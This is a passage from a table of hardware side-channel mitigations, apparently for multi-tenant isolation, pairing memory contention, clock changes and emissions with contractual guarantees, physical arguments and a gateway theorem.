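| Memory contention | Contract for fixed time slots or separate memory controllers | The same physical argument as for caches |
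| Clock changes | Contract that one tenant's power use does not affect another's clock speed | Theorem about the gateway, as long as tokens meet their deadlines at the lowest clock speed |
| Emissions | Physical argument from shielding and distance, plus a contract that tenants cannot read power sensors | Physical argument from shielding, distance and separate power supplies |
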